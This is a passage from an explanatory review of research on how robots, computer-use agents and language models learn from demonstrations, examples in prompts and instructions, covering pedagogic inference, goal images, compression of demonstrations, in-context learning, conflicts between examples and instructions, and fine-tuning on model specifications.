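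Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, trained artificial agents as both teacher and learner. Suppose a green block and a red block are close together, a blue one is further away, and the goal is to have blue next to green. Moving the blue block to the other two would leave it unclear which of them it belongs with. Moving the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. The teacher earned extra reward in training when it could infer its own goal from its own movements, which encouraged movements like the second. The learner earned a similar reward. Together they learned faster and with less confusion about goals than agents without these rewards, especially when there were few demonstrations. Again, though, the same researchers designed both the teacher and the learner.

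A robot that assumes a person is teaching can be misled when she isn't. Suppose the woman is only doing the task in the third room and happens to take the detour along the wall, as she would about half the time. A robot that assumes she is just doing the task gives a probability of 61% to the wrong goal, keeping to the wall. A robot that assumes she is teaching gives it 88%, because a teacher who cared only about the rug would probably have gone the other way.

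Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. They call people and robots "literal" if they act or interpret without regard to teaching, and "pedagogic" if they take it into account. The person and the robot share a payoff, such as the accuracy of the robot's inference, and the four pairings rank as follows:

pedagogic person, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

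The proof has one step for each inequality. First, the pedagogic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal one can't improve the result. Second, the pedagogic person adapts her behaviour to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Third, the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic one can't improve the result either. Therefore, taking a teacher literally is never worse than treating someone who isn't teaching as a teacher.

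In a test on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, the literal robot did better than theory predicts. It identified the rules at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot even when people were trying to teach, though the difference in that case was not statistically significant.

One reason seems to be that people teach in different ways, and some hardly teach at all. Of the people who were showing, only 70.0% fit the pedagogic model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so people must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

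Giving the robot a model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately doesn't necessarily help it infer their goals. Milli and Dragan prove this with a small example, which can be restated in terms of routes. Three people care about the wall and six about the rug, but the robot assumes that both goals are equally common. One of the three and two of the six take the middle route. With a model that has exactly these frequencies (a third of each group), the robot is undecided when it sees someone on the middle route. With a worse model, in which two-thirds of the rug group take that route, the robot favours the rug by two to one. This happens to be the correct ratio, because the model's error cancels out the robot's mistaken assumption about how common the goals are.

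### Recent tests with people and language models

A designer can learn from recordings how people behave with an assistant, instead of assuming that they are literal or pedagogic. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) did this in *AssistanceZero*, for a version of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game set in Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. A person builds a house, and an assistant that hasn't seen the plan tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals.

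The model of the person combined imitation with planning and used data from 18 recorded sessions with five people. Models that only maximised reward were poor at predicting what real people did. Participants in a later study rated the resulting assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate that expert. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant could work out the right height and remove the rest.

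These results show that the shared-reward game can work with real people and a very large number of goals. They are weaker evidence about deliberate teaching, since the participants were building houses rather than giving lessons. The comparison with imitation is also limited because the imitating assistant learned from only about nine sessions of the expert's help.

Language models can also take the teacher's role. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave several models a task from an earlier study of human teachers. The teacher sees a map of connected points with rewards and the route a learner took through it. The learner knows only some of the connections, and the teacher may reveal one more. Some people work out which connections the learner is missing, while others just point to one that leads to large rewards. Most of the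 models chose much as an ideal teacher would, by inferring what the learner didn't know.

In the earlier study, people taught better when they first had to mark three connections that the learner might not know, and the benefit lasted after this step was dropped. The language models also marked sensible connections, but doing so did not reliably improve their teaching and sometimes made it worse. Revealing a connection is more like giving a hint than demonstrating a task, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models would choose examples.

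*TeachBench* (2026) comes closer to that question by studying how language models teach school mathematics. The models often taught less effectively when they had example problems as well as a list of the relevant concepts. They tended to correct errors in the particular example instead of teaching the mathematics behind it.

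## How do images, videos and recorded actions tell a robot or software agent what to do?

In most of the teaching experiments, the learner could read a demonstration exactly, as a series of moves on a grid. A household robot gets a photograph or video instead, and the system has to turn the pixels into something that affects the robot's movements. The usual method is to *condition* the policy on the example, g, by adding it as an input, so that π(a | s) becomes π(a | s, g). The same network can then put a mug in the sink or on the shelf, depending on g. When g is a demonstration given at the time of the task and the network's parameters don't change, engineers call this in-context imitation.

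### Goal images and sketches

Old recordings can supply goal images with no extra work. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) started from 80,000 recordings of people steering a robot arm by remote control at a counter with drawers. The last frame of each recording can serve as the goal. The policy then learns to predict the person's action at each earlier moment from that frame and the recent camera images. It receives both together and learns whatever comparison helps it predict the action, such as whether a can stands further left in the goal than it does now, so nobody has to write a rule for comparing the goal with the present scene.

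In this kind of training, the last frame of a recording has the same light, counter and stray objects as the frames before it, so the policy gets little practice at ignoring differences that don't matter. If someone photographs a laid table at noon and the robot has to lay it in the evening, almost every pixel differs between the photograph and the robot's view. The photograph doesn't indicate whether the newspaper at the edge of the table belongs to the goal. Sundaresan and colleagues also object that someone needs a picture of the finished scene before the robot starts.

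A hand-drawn sketch leaves most of this out, because people don't draw shadows or newspapers they don't care about. The researchers drew 500 sketches of final frames and used them to adapt a network that turns photographs into line drawings. The adapted network then produced sketches for all the other recordings. In training, the goal varied between a plain line drawing, a coloured one and the original photograph, so that the policy would work with different amounts of detail.

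In simple scenes, the sketch policy did about as well as policies that received photographs or instructions. With distracting objects on the counter, people rated its results 1.63 times as high as the photograph policy's for the positions of objects and 1.5 times as high for doing the right task, though these ratios are hard to interpret because a rating scale has no natural zero. An earlier project had found that photographs worked better than sketches, but it had not trained its policy on sketches.

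A sketch or photograph of the result doesn't show how to achieve it. In *JEDI*, Liang, He and colleagues (2026) built simulated tasks in which a robot puts two objects into a container. The demonstrations differ in which object goes in first, but the final scene meets the same goal either way, so a picture of the full container can't convey the order. It also can't convey where to grip the objects. Nor can a picture of the result show what the robot must not do along the way. For example, a photograph of a laid table would look the same even if the robot had carried every full glass over an open laptop.

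### What survives compression

A demonstration can show the order of steps, but a recording contains hundreds of images and motor readings, and a policy can't reprocess them all before each movement. Software therefore compresses the recording, and the software's training determines which details it keeps.

*Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks* (Yu and Mooney, 2022) presents DeL-TaCo, a method that compresses each demonstration into one picture of two or four frames placed side by side. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for an instruction. Training makes the numbers for a demonstration resemble those for its own instruction more than those for other instructions. An earlier method trained the two lists to be equal, in which case the demonstration adds no information to the instruction. That earlier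 method succeeded in 6.7% of attempts in Yu and Mooney's tests.

Their simulated robot had to put one of three objects into one of two containers. Suppose the demonstration shows a cup going into a red container at the front left. If the containers have since moved, the robot can't tell from the demonstration alone whether the cup belongs in the red one, the front one or the left one. The instruction specifies which, while the demonstration helps when the instruction names an object the robot has never come across. On 102 new tasks, the robot succeeded in 17.1% of attempts with only the instruction, 20.8% with only the demonstration and 25.8% with both. All three rates are far below the 69.3% reached by a policy trained directly on the test tasks.

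Yu and Mooney also estimated that adding the instruction helped about as much as 50 further demonstrations per task. The estimate is rough because the policy without instructions reached 24.6% after training on 25 extra demonstrations and 26.1% after 50, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Liang and colleagues' more recent system, JEDI, reduces each demonstration to eight lists of numbers, and its training is designed to preserve the manner of the task. A second network receives these lists and the robot's present view, and it has to predict what the scene will look like at the next stage of the robot's own attempt, such as the moment when the gripper closes. Much of that scene is predictable from the present view alone, so the network could ignore the demonstration. To prevent this, the training also swaps in a wrong demonstration and applies a penalty:

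penalty = max(0, m + error with the right demonstration − error with the wrong one)

The penalty is zero only when the wrong demonstration makes the prediction worse by at least the margin m. The wrong demonstrations show either another task or the same task done differently.

When the instruction didn't mention the order of the two objects, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of attempts. The same policy did so in 52.2%, about chance, when the compression was trained only on how closely the robot's actions matched the recorded ones. Contrasting each demonstration with other tasks raised this to 57.4%, so most of the gain came from contrasting it with the same task in the opposite order.

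The designers therefore had to know in advance that order might matter. When they contrasted only demonstrations with different grip heights, the robot followed the demonstrated order in 62.4% of attempts. The robot may still mostly miss a detail of how a task is done if the designers didn't think to contrast demonstrations that differ in it.

Another variation supports the point about goal images. On a broader set of tasks, the robot's success rate with a single demonstration fell from 79.8% to 68.2% when Liang and colleagues trained the compression to predict the last frame instead of the next stage.

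### Does the robot use the demonstration?

A robot that succeeds after receiving a demonstration may not have needed it. *StellaVLA* (2026) tested this by removing the demonstration or replacing it with the wrong one. Its system turns demonstrations into text. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, divides each recording into stages and describes the aim of each one ("Reach for the handle of the blue mug"). Ordinary code then adds a description of the movement in words and numbers. The robot receives this text along with a few images from the recording, its instruction and its current camera view.

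The experiment used four sets of simulated household tasks and changed nothing but the demonstration:

| Set of tasks | Success with the right demonstration | With none | With one from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (similar scenes, different goals) | 99.6% | 24.8% | 0.0% |
| Object | 99.0% | 94.4% | 52.0% |
| Spatial | 99.6% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Long | 96.8% | 58.2% | 55.0% |

The demonstration mattered most where the scene gave the least indication of the goal. The 0.0% means that the robot never completed the right task, even though it still had the correct instruction. It doesn't establish whether the robot carried out the wrong task it had been shown.

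A comparison model with the same design as StellaVLA, but without demonstrations or the extra training in describing movements, reached 96.2% on the same tasks from instructions alone. StellaVLA apparently scored only 24.8% because it had never had to do these tasks without a demonstration in training, and so had come to depend on one even where an instruction would usually have been enough.

JEDI instead gave priority to the instruction when it conflicted with the demonstrations. Liang and colleagues told the robot which object to put away first and gave it eight demonstrations of the opposite order. In simulation, it completed the task in the instructed order in 78.8% of 80 trials, compared with 45.0% for the version with ordinary compression. On a real robot, it followed the instruction in eight of ten conflicts. The simulated result comes from only two pairs of objects, and the robot's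 success rate was lower (70.0% of 20 trials) when the demonstrations agreed with the instruction, probably by chance.

Training probably explains part of the contrast between the two systems, though they differ in many other ways. A fifth of JEDI's training samples included demonstrations of other tasks, which gave it some training in ignoring demonstrations that didn't fit. StellaVLA's demonstrations always came from the right task. A person who says "green first" and then picks up the red block may have misspoken or may have picked up the wrong block, so neither the instruction nor the demonstration should always take priority. Designers' choice of training data may determine which one a system follows, even if they never considered the question.

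*StellaVLA* also compares the effects of the images and the text in a demonstration. On the standard tasks, the trained model succeeded in 98.8% of attempts with text alone, the same as with both, and in 92.9% with images alone. The gap was wider on a test that changed the camera position, lighting, layout and other conditions, where the model succeeded in 84.4% of attempts with text alone and 75.7% with images alone.

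Of the models trained on only one of the two, the image-only model did slightly better on the standard tasks (98.4% against 97.3%) but worse under changed conditions (78.7% against 85.0%). *StellaVLA* suggests that images let a model match how the demonstration looks to how the current scene looks, which fails once the scene changes. Using a photograph of the goal causes the same problem.

The text came from a demonstration and included the gripper's displacement along three axes, which nobody would say aloud, so this result isn't evidence in favor of ordinary instructions. The vision-language model inferred the purpose of each stage from the video and the instruction, and if it guessed wrong, the robot would receive that guess as though it were part of the demonstration.

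### Keeping the plan separate from the progress

A demonstration shows how a task should go, but not how far the robot has got. If a cup slips out of the gripper, the video continues as though the cup were still there. *RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) handles this with two memories. The first stores the demonstration before the robot starts and then stays fixed. The second records what the robot saw and did after each step. The policy uses the demonstration first, then adjusts the result to the robot's actual progress.

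They tested several arrangements on five simulated tasks that the robot had practised:

| What the policy could consult | Success |
|---|---|
| No demonstration | 62.0% |
| Demonstration only | 71.5% |
| Demonstration and progress in one memory | 73.0% |
| Separate memories, consulted in parallel | 82.0% |
| Separate memories, demonstration first | 89.5% |

Recording progress helped very little when the record was stored in the same memory as the demonstration. The researchers think the changing record interferes with the stable plan.

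The results were much worse on five tasks that the robot had not practised. Given a human demonstration of each, its average success rate was 11.5%. It succeeded 47.5% of the time at folding a box, but averaged 2.5% on the other four tasks. Zero-WAM, a competing system trained on a large collection of paired human and robot videos, reached 22.0%.

A real robot arm using StellaVLA never completed the one unfamiliar task it was given, putting blocks in a different drawer, although it got about halfway on average. Liang and colleagues report better results on new tasks but say that these tasks must consist of movements the robot already knows. For now, a demonstration mostly helps a robot choose among its existing skills and adjust them, and rarely teaches it new ones.

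### From a hand to a gripper

People would find it easiest to demonstrate with their own hands, but this raises the correspondence problem between different bodies again. A two-fingered gripper can't reproduce what five fingers do, so someone has to decide which parts of the hand correspond to parts of the robot.

JEDI tracks a person's wrist, the tips of the thumb and index finger, and the gap between them, ignoring the other three fingers. It matches these to points on the robot's arm and gripper, and it also tracks the objects. The system then trains on a mixture of human videos and robot recordings, and the compressed human video must help predict the next stage of the robot's attempt. The robot therefore uses the video as information about what should happen next and produces its own commands instead of copying the path of the hand.

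A real robot with two arms succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts at five new tasks when it was given eight films of humans doing each task, and in 23 when it was given eight robot recordings of each instead. The tracked points seem to matter, since removing them lowered success from 15 of 20 attempts to 11 in a smaller test. The researchers also needed 80 human and 80 robot demonstrations of other tasks, recorded in the same workspace. They don't claim that the robot could learn from films made elsewhere.

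StellaVLA translates demonstrations into text, so the same description, such as "move five centimetres forward and close", can apply to a human hand or a robot arm. In one test, replacing robot demonstrations with human ones hardly changed the model's next action. The gripper opening, for example, differed by less than 0.05 millimetres. But removing the demonstration altogether changed the next action only about three times as much as replacing it did. The demonstrations had so little influence on any single action that this test can't show how well they carried over from one body to the other.

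Ma and colleagues found that success rates were almost the same with a video of a human (89.5%) and a robot video that the software picked from its own training collection (90.0%). The robot video avoids the correspondence problem, and the user doesn't have to demonstrate anything. However, the software chooses it by comparing the instruction and the opening scene with those of stored recordings, so the video can help the robot recall a skill but can't convey a wish that the user left out of her instruction.

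### Letting words mark what matters

Inverse reinforcement learning can use an instruction to decide which parts of a demonstration matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) tested this with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot represents each situation with 19 numbers, such as the positions of its gripper, the laptop and the person. A path that curves away from the laptop may also pass closer to the person, so it fits a preference for staying near the person as well as one for avoiding the laptop.

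Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant and everything else as irrelevant. During training, the software changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward function for reacting:

penalty = Σ |r(situation with one irrelevant number changed) − r(original situation)|

Here r is the reward the robot has inferred so far, and the sum runs over the irrelevant numbers and the recorded situations. If the inferred reward goes up when only the person's position has changed, the robot has mistakenly treated that position as important, and training corrects the mistake. Deleting the irrelevant numbers instead worked badly when a language model had chosen them, because a number deleted by mistake can't be recovered.

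Each simulated person could like, dislike or ignore each of five features of a path, such as its distance from the laptop, which gives 242 possible preferences. An older method gave the reward function the same instructions but didn't mark anything as irrelevant. It needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to rate paths equally well. On a real robot, with 1,200 demonstrations by two experts, the chosen paths fell short of the best available path by 44.8% less with the new method than with the old one.

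The demonstration can also clarify the instruction. If the person says only "Stay away", a language model compares her path with the shortest path between the same two points to infer what she was avoiding. The robot made the same comparison itself to interpret the detour round the rug. In a test where only one feature mattered at a time, the language model's suggestions included the right instruction in 76.4% of cases.

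The method can only mark features that the robot already represents. The 19 numbers include the laptop's position but not, for instance, whether the mug is full.

### Recordings of a screen

*Work2Skill* (2026) points out that software agents that operate a computer through its windows and buttons largely avoid the correspondence problem, because they use the same controls as people. The paper adds that a screen recording still leaves some things unexplained. The recording may show a click 400 pixels from the left and 230 from the top, but not which control was there or why the user chose it.

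Work2Skill's recorder combines video with mouse and keyboard events and, where available, the accessibility tree, a list of the names and types of the controls on the screen. With this list, a click at certain coordinates can be identified as a click on a button called "Save draft". An agent inspects the recording, returning to particular moments when something is unclear, and writes a text file of instructions, called a skill. Another agent can later follow the skill without seeing the recording.

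Even if a recording identifies every button by name, it doesn't show which parts should change next time. Suppose an employee records herself claiming back a taxi fare. She attaches Tuesday's receipt, enters 18 euros, selects her manager's name and compares the total with the receipt before submitting the claim. Next month, the receipt and the amount will be different. The manager may be the same for every claim or only for claims under 50 euros. The comparison may be a company rule or her own habit. Halbert gave up on having SmallStar infer a user's reasons.

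Work2Skill leaves this inference to a language model, with written guidance. The model should replace details of the particular case with general descriptions, but keep the rules for choosing between options, the steps that depend on each other and the stopping point. If the recording doesn't settle a question, the skill must either include a check for the next agent to make or state the limitation. Before the agent finishes, software confirms that the file has the right form and that the agent used the required tools, but nothing confirms that the skill is correct.

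The researchers collected 350 successful recordings, about eight and a half hours' worth, and tested the skills with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a set of personal office tasks, agents with the skills scored an average of 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 higher than agents without them. On more general computer tasks, they scored 3.11 to 7.50 points higher. The agents did the same tasks that people had recorded, so the comparison shows that a recording can pass on a working procedure, but it is a weak test of whether the skill separated the general rule from the details of a particular recording.

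Companies already offer this kind of teaching to users. *Work2Skill* mentions OpenAI's Record & Replay and the "Record a skill" feature of Anthropic's Claude. Online tutorial videos are another source, and *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) studies how an agent can find and use them while it works. These videos also have to be converted into steps, and because they are made for a general audience, they can explain how a program works but not how a particular office uses it.

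*UI-Mate* (2026) lets the user correct a model's interpretation of her demonstration. It records her doing a task once on a Mac, and a vision-language model compares the screen at each action with the screen just afterwards to describe what the action did. The model groups the steps into named subtasks, which she can correct, much as SmallStar's users could correct its description of a chosen icon. UI-Mate stores her corrections separately from the model's version, so neither overwrites the other. She also chooses which saved workflow to attach to a new task, so the agent doesn't have to infer from one recording when the procedure applies.

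## What do language models take from examples in a prompt?

A language model can receive examples as part of its input, much as the robots received demonstrations. This is called *in-context learning*. The examples influence how the model continues the text, but they don't change its parameters, so a new conversation starts without them.

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) give an example prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, then leaves the answer for Egypt blank. The examples fit "give the capital", which most people would infer, but they also fit "give the largest city", because Tokyo, Santiago and Paris are the largest cities in their countries. Both rules give Cairo for Egypt, but for Canada the first gives Ottawa and the second gives Toronto. Adding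 Turkey and Ankara to the examples would rule out the second rule, since Turkey's largest city is Istanbul. Adding the sentence "Give the capital of each country" would also rule it out.

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning works like Bayesian inference about which task a text contains. If so, the first three examples can't help the model choose between these two rules, just as repeating the walk in the first room never showed whether the rug or the wall mattered.

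### Do the answers in the examples matter?

Early evidence suggested that the answers in a prompt's examples matter surprisingly little. When Min and colleagues (2022) replaced them with random ones, performance often hardly changed. Under the usual interpretation, summarised in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026), the models relied more on the format, the kind of input and the meaning of the answer words, which together pointed to a task they had already learned in training. For example, a prompt that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" at random still shows that the inputs are reviews and that the answer should be one of those two words, and that may be enough for a model that can already recognise praise.

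Examples of this kind select a skill the model already has, so they may not work for a user whose rule is unusual. Goworek and Dubossarsky report that later studies, including one by Wei and colleagues (2023), found that the existing meanings of words limit which new rules a model picks up from examples. If a user consistently labels good reviews "negative", the word's ordinary meaning makes her rule harder for the model to pick up.

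In other prompts, the answers influence the model too much. Suppose a prompt asks how many letters there are in "cat", "sun" and "hat", gives the answer 3 each time, and then asks about "horse". The examples fit both "count the letters" and "write 3". *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models on eight simple tasks in which the sample answers were all the same or formed a sequence such as 1, 2, 3, but the correct answer to the last question broke the pattern. The smaller model, OLMo3-7B, strongly tended to continue the pattern. On a letter-counting task, it stayed near 0% correct throughout pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Given the same prompts, the larger OLMo3-32B did the intended task more often, but it could suddenly lose this ability during training.

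A repeated answer is therefore an incidental feature that a prompt's author can easily overlook, since each example is correct on its own.

### Examples and instructions inside the model

Davidson and colleagues investigated whether a model represents a task the same way when it is given examples as when it is given an instruction. They used *function vectors*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. A function vector is a list of numbers that represents a task. Adding it to a model's internal activity can make the model do that task even if the prompt doesn't specify it.

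The vector comes from the model's *attention heads*, small components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. Each head adds its own list of numbers to the model's internal state. The researchers extract a function vector in four steps:

1. They give the model prompts with correct examples, keep those that it answers correctly, and record what each head adds at the end of the prompt. They average this over 100 prompts.
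2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Japan might be paired with Paris. The prompt then no longer shows the right rule.
3. In a shuffled prompt, they replace one head's output with its average from the first step and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises. They repeat this for every head.
4. They select the 20 heads with the largest effects across all tasks and add up those heads' averages for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

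To extract vectors from instructions, the researchers had a larger model write many instructions for each task and kept the five that worked best. They used unrelated text in place of the shuffled examples. The study covered 50 datasets of simple tasks. They left out a few classification tasks because a short instruction, unlike examples, might not make the form of the answer clear.

Instructions did produce working function vectors. In the best models, adding one to a prompt with no examples or instructions raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the models mostly used different heads for the two kinds of prompt. The top 20 heads for examples and the top 20 for instructions had seven in common in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. These counts were the same before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. Even four is more than chance would produce, since two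 random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average.

Learning from examples seems to be a more basic ability than following instructions. In another family of models, OLMo 2, vectors from examples worked at every stage of training. Vectors from instructions became more effective after fine-tuning on sample answers, and again after training on people's preferences between answers.

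Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information, which would support the common practice of putting both examples and instructions in a prompt. However, Davidson and colleagues found that adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well, so part of the gain may come from amplification. They also note that failing to find a common representation doesn't prove there is none. Their main models had only three and eight billion parameters.

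### When examples contradict an instruction

Training seemed to affect whether the robots in the previous section gave priority to a demonstration or an instruction. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) studied this conflict in 13 language models. In one version, a user asks the model to answer every question with "USA". The researchers then add up to 50 questions, each followed by the reply "EU", written in the model's place. Finally, the user asks one more question and the model answers for itself.

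In tests like this one, with a fixed phrase as the answer, the models followed the instruction 27% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B, and scores on standard tests of ability didn't predict how often a model would follow the instruction. When the models had to write full answers, such as translating questions into Russian after a series of French translations, they followed the instruction 43% of the time.

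Two further tests on three of the models suggest why. In one, the models had to read each question and classify it with a single word, and the contrary replies were all "economics". They stopped following the instruction about as easily as they did with fixed phrases. In the other, they had to ignore the questions and write varied sentences about a topic, while the earlier replies were about a different topic. They followed this instruction at least as well as when they had to write full answers to the questions. The models apparently kept to the instruction because the replies were varied, since having to think about the question made little difference and identical replies are the easiest to copy.

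How often some models followed the instruction depended heavily on which phrase it required. Claude Opus 4.6 followed it 87% of the time when the required phrase was "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" and the earlier replies said the opposite. It followed the instruction only 6% of the time when the required phrase was swapped with the one in the earlier replies. For nine of the 13 models, however, the difference was less than ten percentage points.

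Letting a model reason before it answers also helped. Hermes-4 70B followed fixed-phrase instructions 68% of the time with reasoning and 2% without it. GPT-5.2 improved from 57% to 92% on the tasks with full answers. Hermes-4 still made some mistakes when it reasoned. After 43 French translations, it wrote in its reasoning that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake. In another case, its reasoning reached the answer "USA", but it then answered "EU".

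In the first of these failures, the model at least tries to work out what the user wants. Someone who received 43 French translations without complaining might be happy with French. But the user never presented these replies as examples of what she wanted, and they looked like the model's own earlier mistakes. Developers often write sample answers into a prompt in the same format as a model's earlier replies, so a model can't always tell from the format whether to imitate a reply or correct it.

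Goworek and Dubossarsky found that a single sentence can undo an instruction. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and then gave it an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word (here, "letter") from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

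The researchers then inserted another sentence after the instruction. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the word in its new sense, changed almost nothing. "The mouse eats crumbs", an ordinary sentence that doesn't mention the instruction, made "mouse" the more likely ending again. Such sentences had little effect without the instruction, so their influence depended on how they related to it.

A tendency to repeat recent words can't fully explain this, because when the instruction was to interpret "mouse" as "letter", the sentence about the mouse and the crumbs made the model less likely to write "mouse" in place of "letter". The study tested only one model, though. Also, its instruction was about how to read a word, while the test measured which word the model wrote, and someone who has agreed to read "letter" as "mouse" might still reasonably write "mouse".

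### Showing a model what not to do

If a model tends to copy what is in its prompt, an example of a mistake may encourage the mistake. Prompts for language-model agents contain many such examples, because when an agent sends a faulty command to another program, the software around the model usually adds both the command and the error message to the prompt. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this makes the model less likely to send the same command again. It made the six small models tested, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, more likely to repeat the command.

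The main test used a simulated office with 12 tools, such as ones for finding contacts and creating calendar entries. Gumaan altered correct commands in fixed ways, for example by leaving out a required detail, and measured how likely each model was to write the faulty command before and after seeing it fail. The faulty command's average probability among four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they reproduced the faulty command exactly in 19% of cases, up from 0%. Nearly all the exact copies came from three models of one family, but the faulty command became more likely in all six models.

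Gumaan separated the effect of seeing the command from the effect of learning that it had failed. To do this, he replaced the error message with a neutral reply, "Call recorded":

total change = change after the command and a neutral reply + further change when the reply reports a failure

Both changes are in the logarithm of the command's probability. The first part accounted for 83% of the total. Neither a more detailed error message nor an instruction not to repeat failed commands made a measurable difference. Replacing the command with a short description of the error removed 76% of the effect. In another test, the note "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well as the description, so the main problem was having the command's exact text in the prompt.

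He also let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself:

| What happens after a failed command | Failed commands that repeat an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt shows the command and the error | 31% | 42% |
| It also tells the model not to repeat failed commands | 24% | 58% |
| The software deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |
| The prompt describes the error without the command | 16% | 33% |
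| The prompt shows both, but the software blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the attempt worked worst because the model then received the same prompt as before. It always chose the most likely continuation, so it wrote the same command again. Blocking repeats prevented most of the loops but didn't help the model find the right command. The instruction raised the number of tasks solved, but Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the improvement. Its effect on repetition could be due to chance. The difference between 42% and 33% is only two of the 24 tasks.

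The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family. The largest model Gumaan tested is far smaller than the models companies now offer, so his results don't show whether negative examples backfire in those too. For small models, it seems safer to describe a mistake than to quote it.

### Choosing examples for an agent

Examples of success have clearer benefits for agents. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested them with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The agent wrote code to use AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for things like email, payments and shopping. Each example was a complete record of another task, with the agent's reasoning, its commands and the apps' responses.

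Writing such records by hand takes a long time, so the researchers had GPT-4o produce them. It attempted 147 training tasks, and software checked the results. The model then retried the tasks it had failed, using records of its successful attempts as examples. The whole process produced demonstrations for 141 of the tasks.

The researchers then compared several ways of choosing demonstrations for 168 new tasks. These tasks were made up of 56 scenarios with three versions each, so they also counted the scenarios in which the agent solved all three:

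| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved | All three versions solved | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One written by hand, the same for every task | 50.6% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One of the agent's records, chosen at random | 58.9% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The record with the most similar task description | 64.0% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two records chosen as a set | 65.8% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

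The set method looks for two records that together cover the new task. If the task is to find a song and email its title to a friend, the two most similar records might both be about finding songs. A better pair would include one about sending email.

A randomly chosen record provided more than three-quarters of the total improvement, from 35.1% to 58.9%. It came from the same simulated environment, so it probably showed the agent how to use the apps and format its commands, even when the task was different. Min and colleagues similarly found that models can take format and subject from examples with the wrong answers. Choosing relevant records mattered more for consistency, raising the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three versions from 37.5% to 53.6%.

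Demonstrations also helped with harder tasks involving apps that none of the records included. The agent solved 38.7% of these tasks with two selected records, compared with 33.6% with the handwritten one. But each extra record adds around 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task, because the model processes the whole prompt again at every step.

Gupta and colleagues therefore also tried short excerpts. The software selects excerpts that match the agent's current reasoning and shows them for one step only. They add very little to the cost of running the agent and generally helped, but less than complete records did. They didn't improve results further when the prompt already contained the best pair.

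The automatic checks test the final state of the apps and any answer the task requires. They can reject a record that leaves unwanted changes, but a record that reaches the right result by luck or by a roundabout route will pass, and the software may then show it to the agent as an example.

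## Does fine-tuning on good behaviour teach the reasons for it?

Developers who want a language model to behave well in every conversation use *fine-tuning*, because they can't rely on examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, here mostly on conversations in which an assistant replies as it should.

Some developers also write a *model specification*, a document that describes how their model should behave and why. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called Claude's constitution. Sample conversations show the behaviour that such a document describes, but not which principle is behind it. Suppose a customer asks which of two cables she needs, and the assistant replies that the cheaper one will do. The reply fits a rule of telling customers the truth, a rule of saving them money and a rule of recommending that brand. A thousand similar conversations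 would fit all three rules too, as long as the cheaper cable was always good enough. The rules would lead to different replies if a customer asked about a cheap cable that overheats.

### Two values from the same cheeses

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created this kind of ambiguity on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from valuing affordable things, valuing American things, or just liking cream cheese.

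Their method adds a stage of training before the fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on a large collection of machine-written documents that discuss its specification. The cheese experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences. One explained them by affordability and the other by a liking for American culture.
2. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first specification and another copy on documents about the second.
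3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same cheese conversations.
4. They tested both on subjects that the conversations never mentioned.

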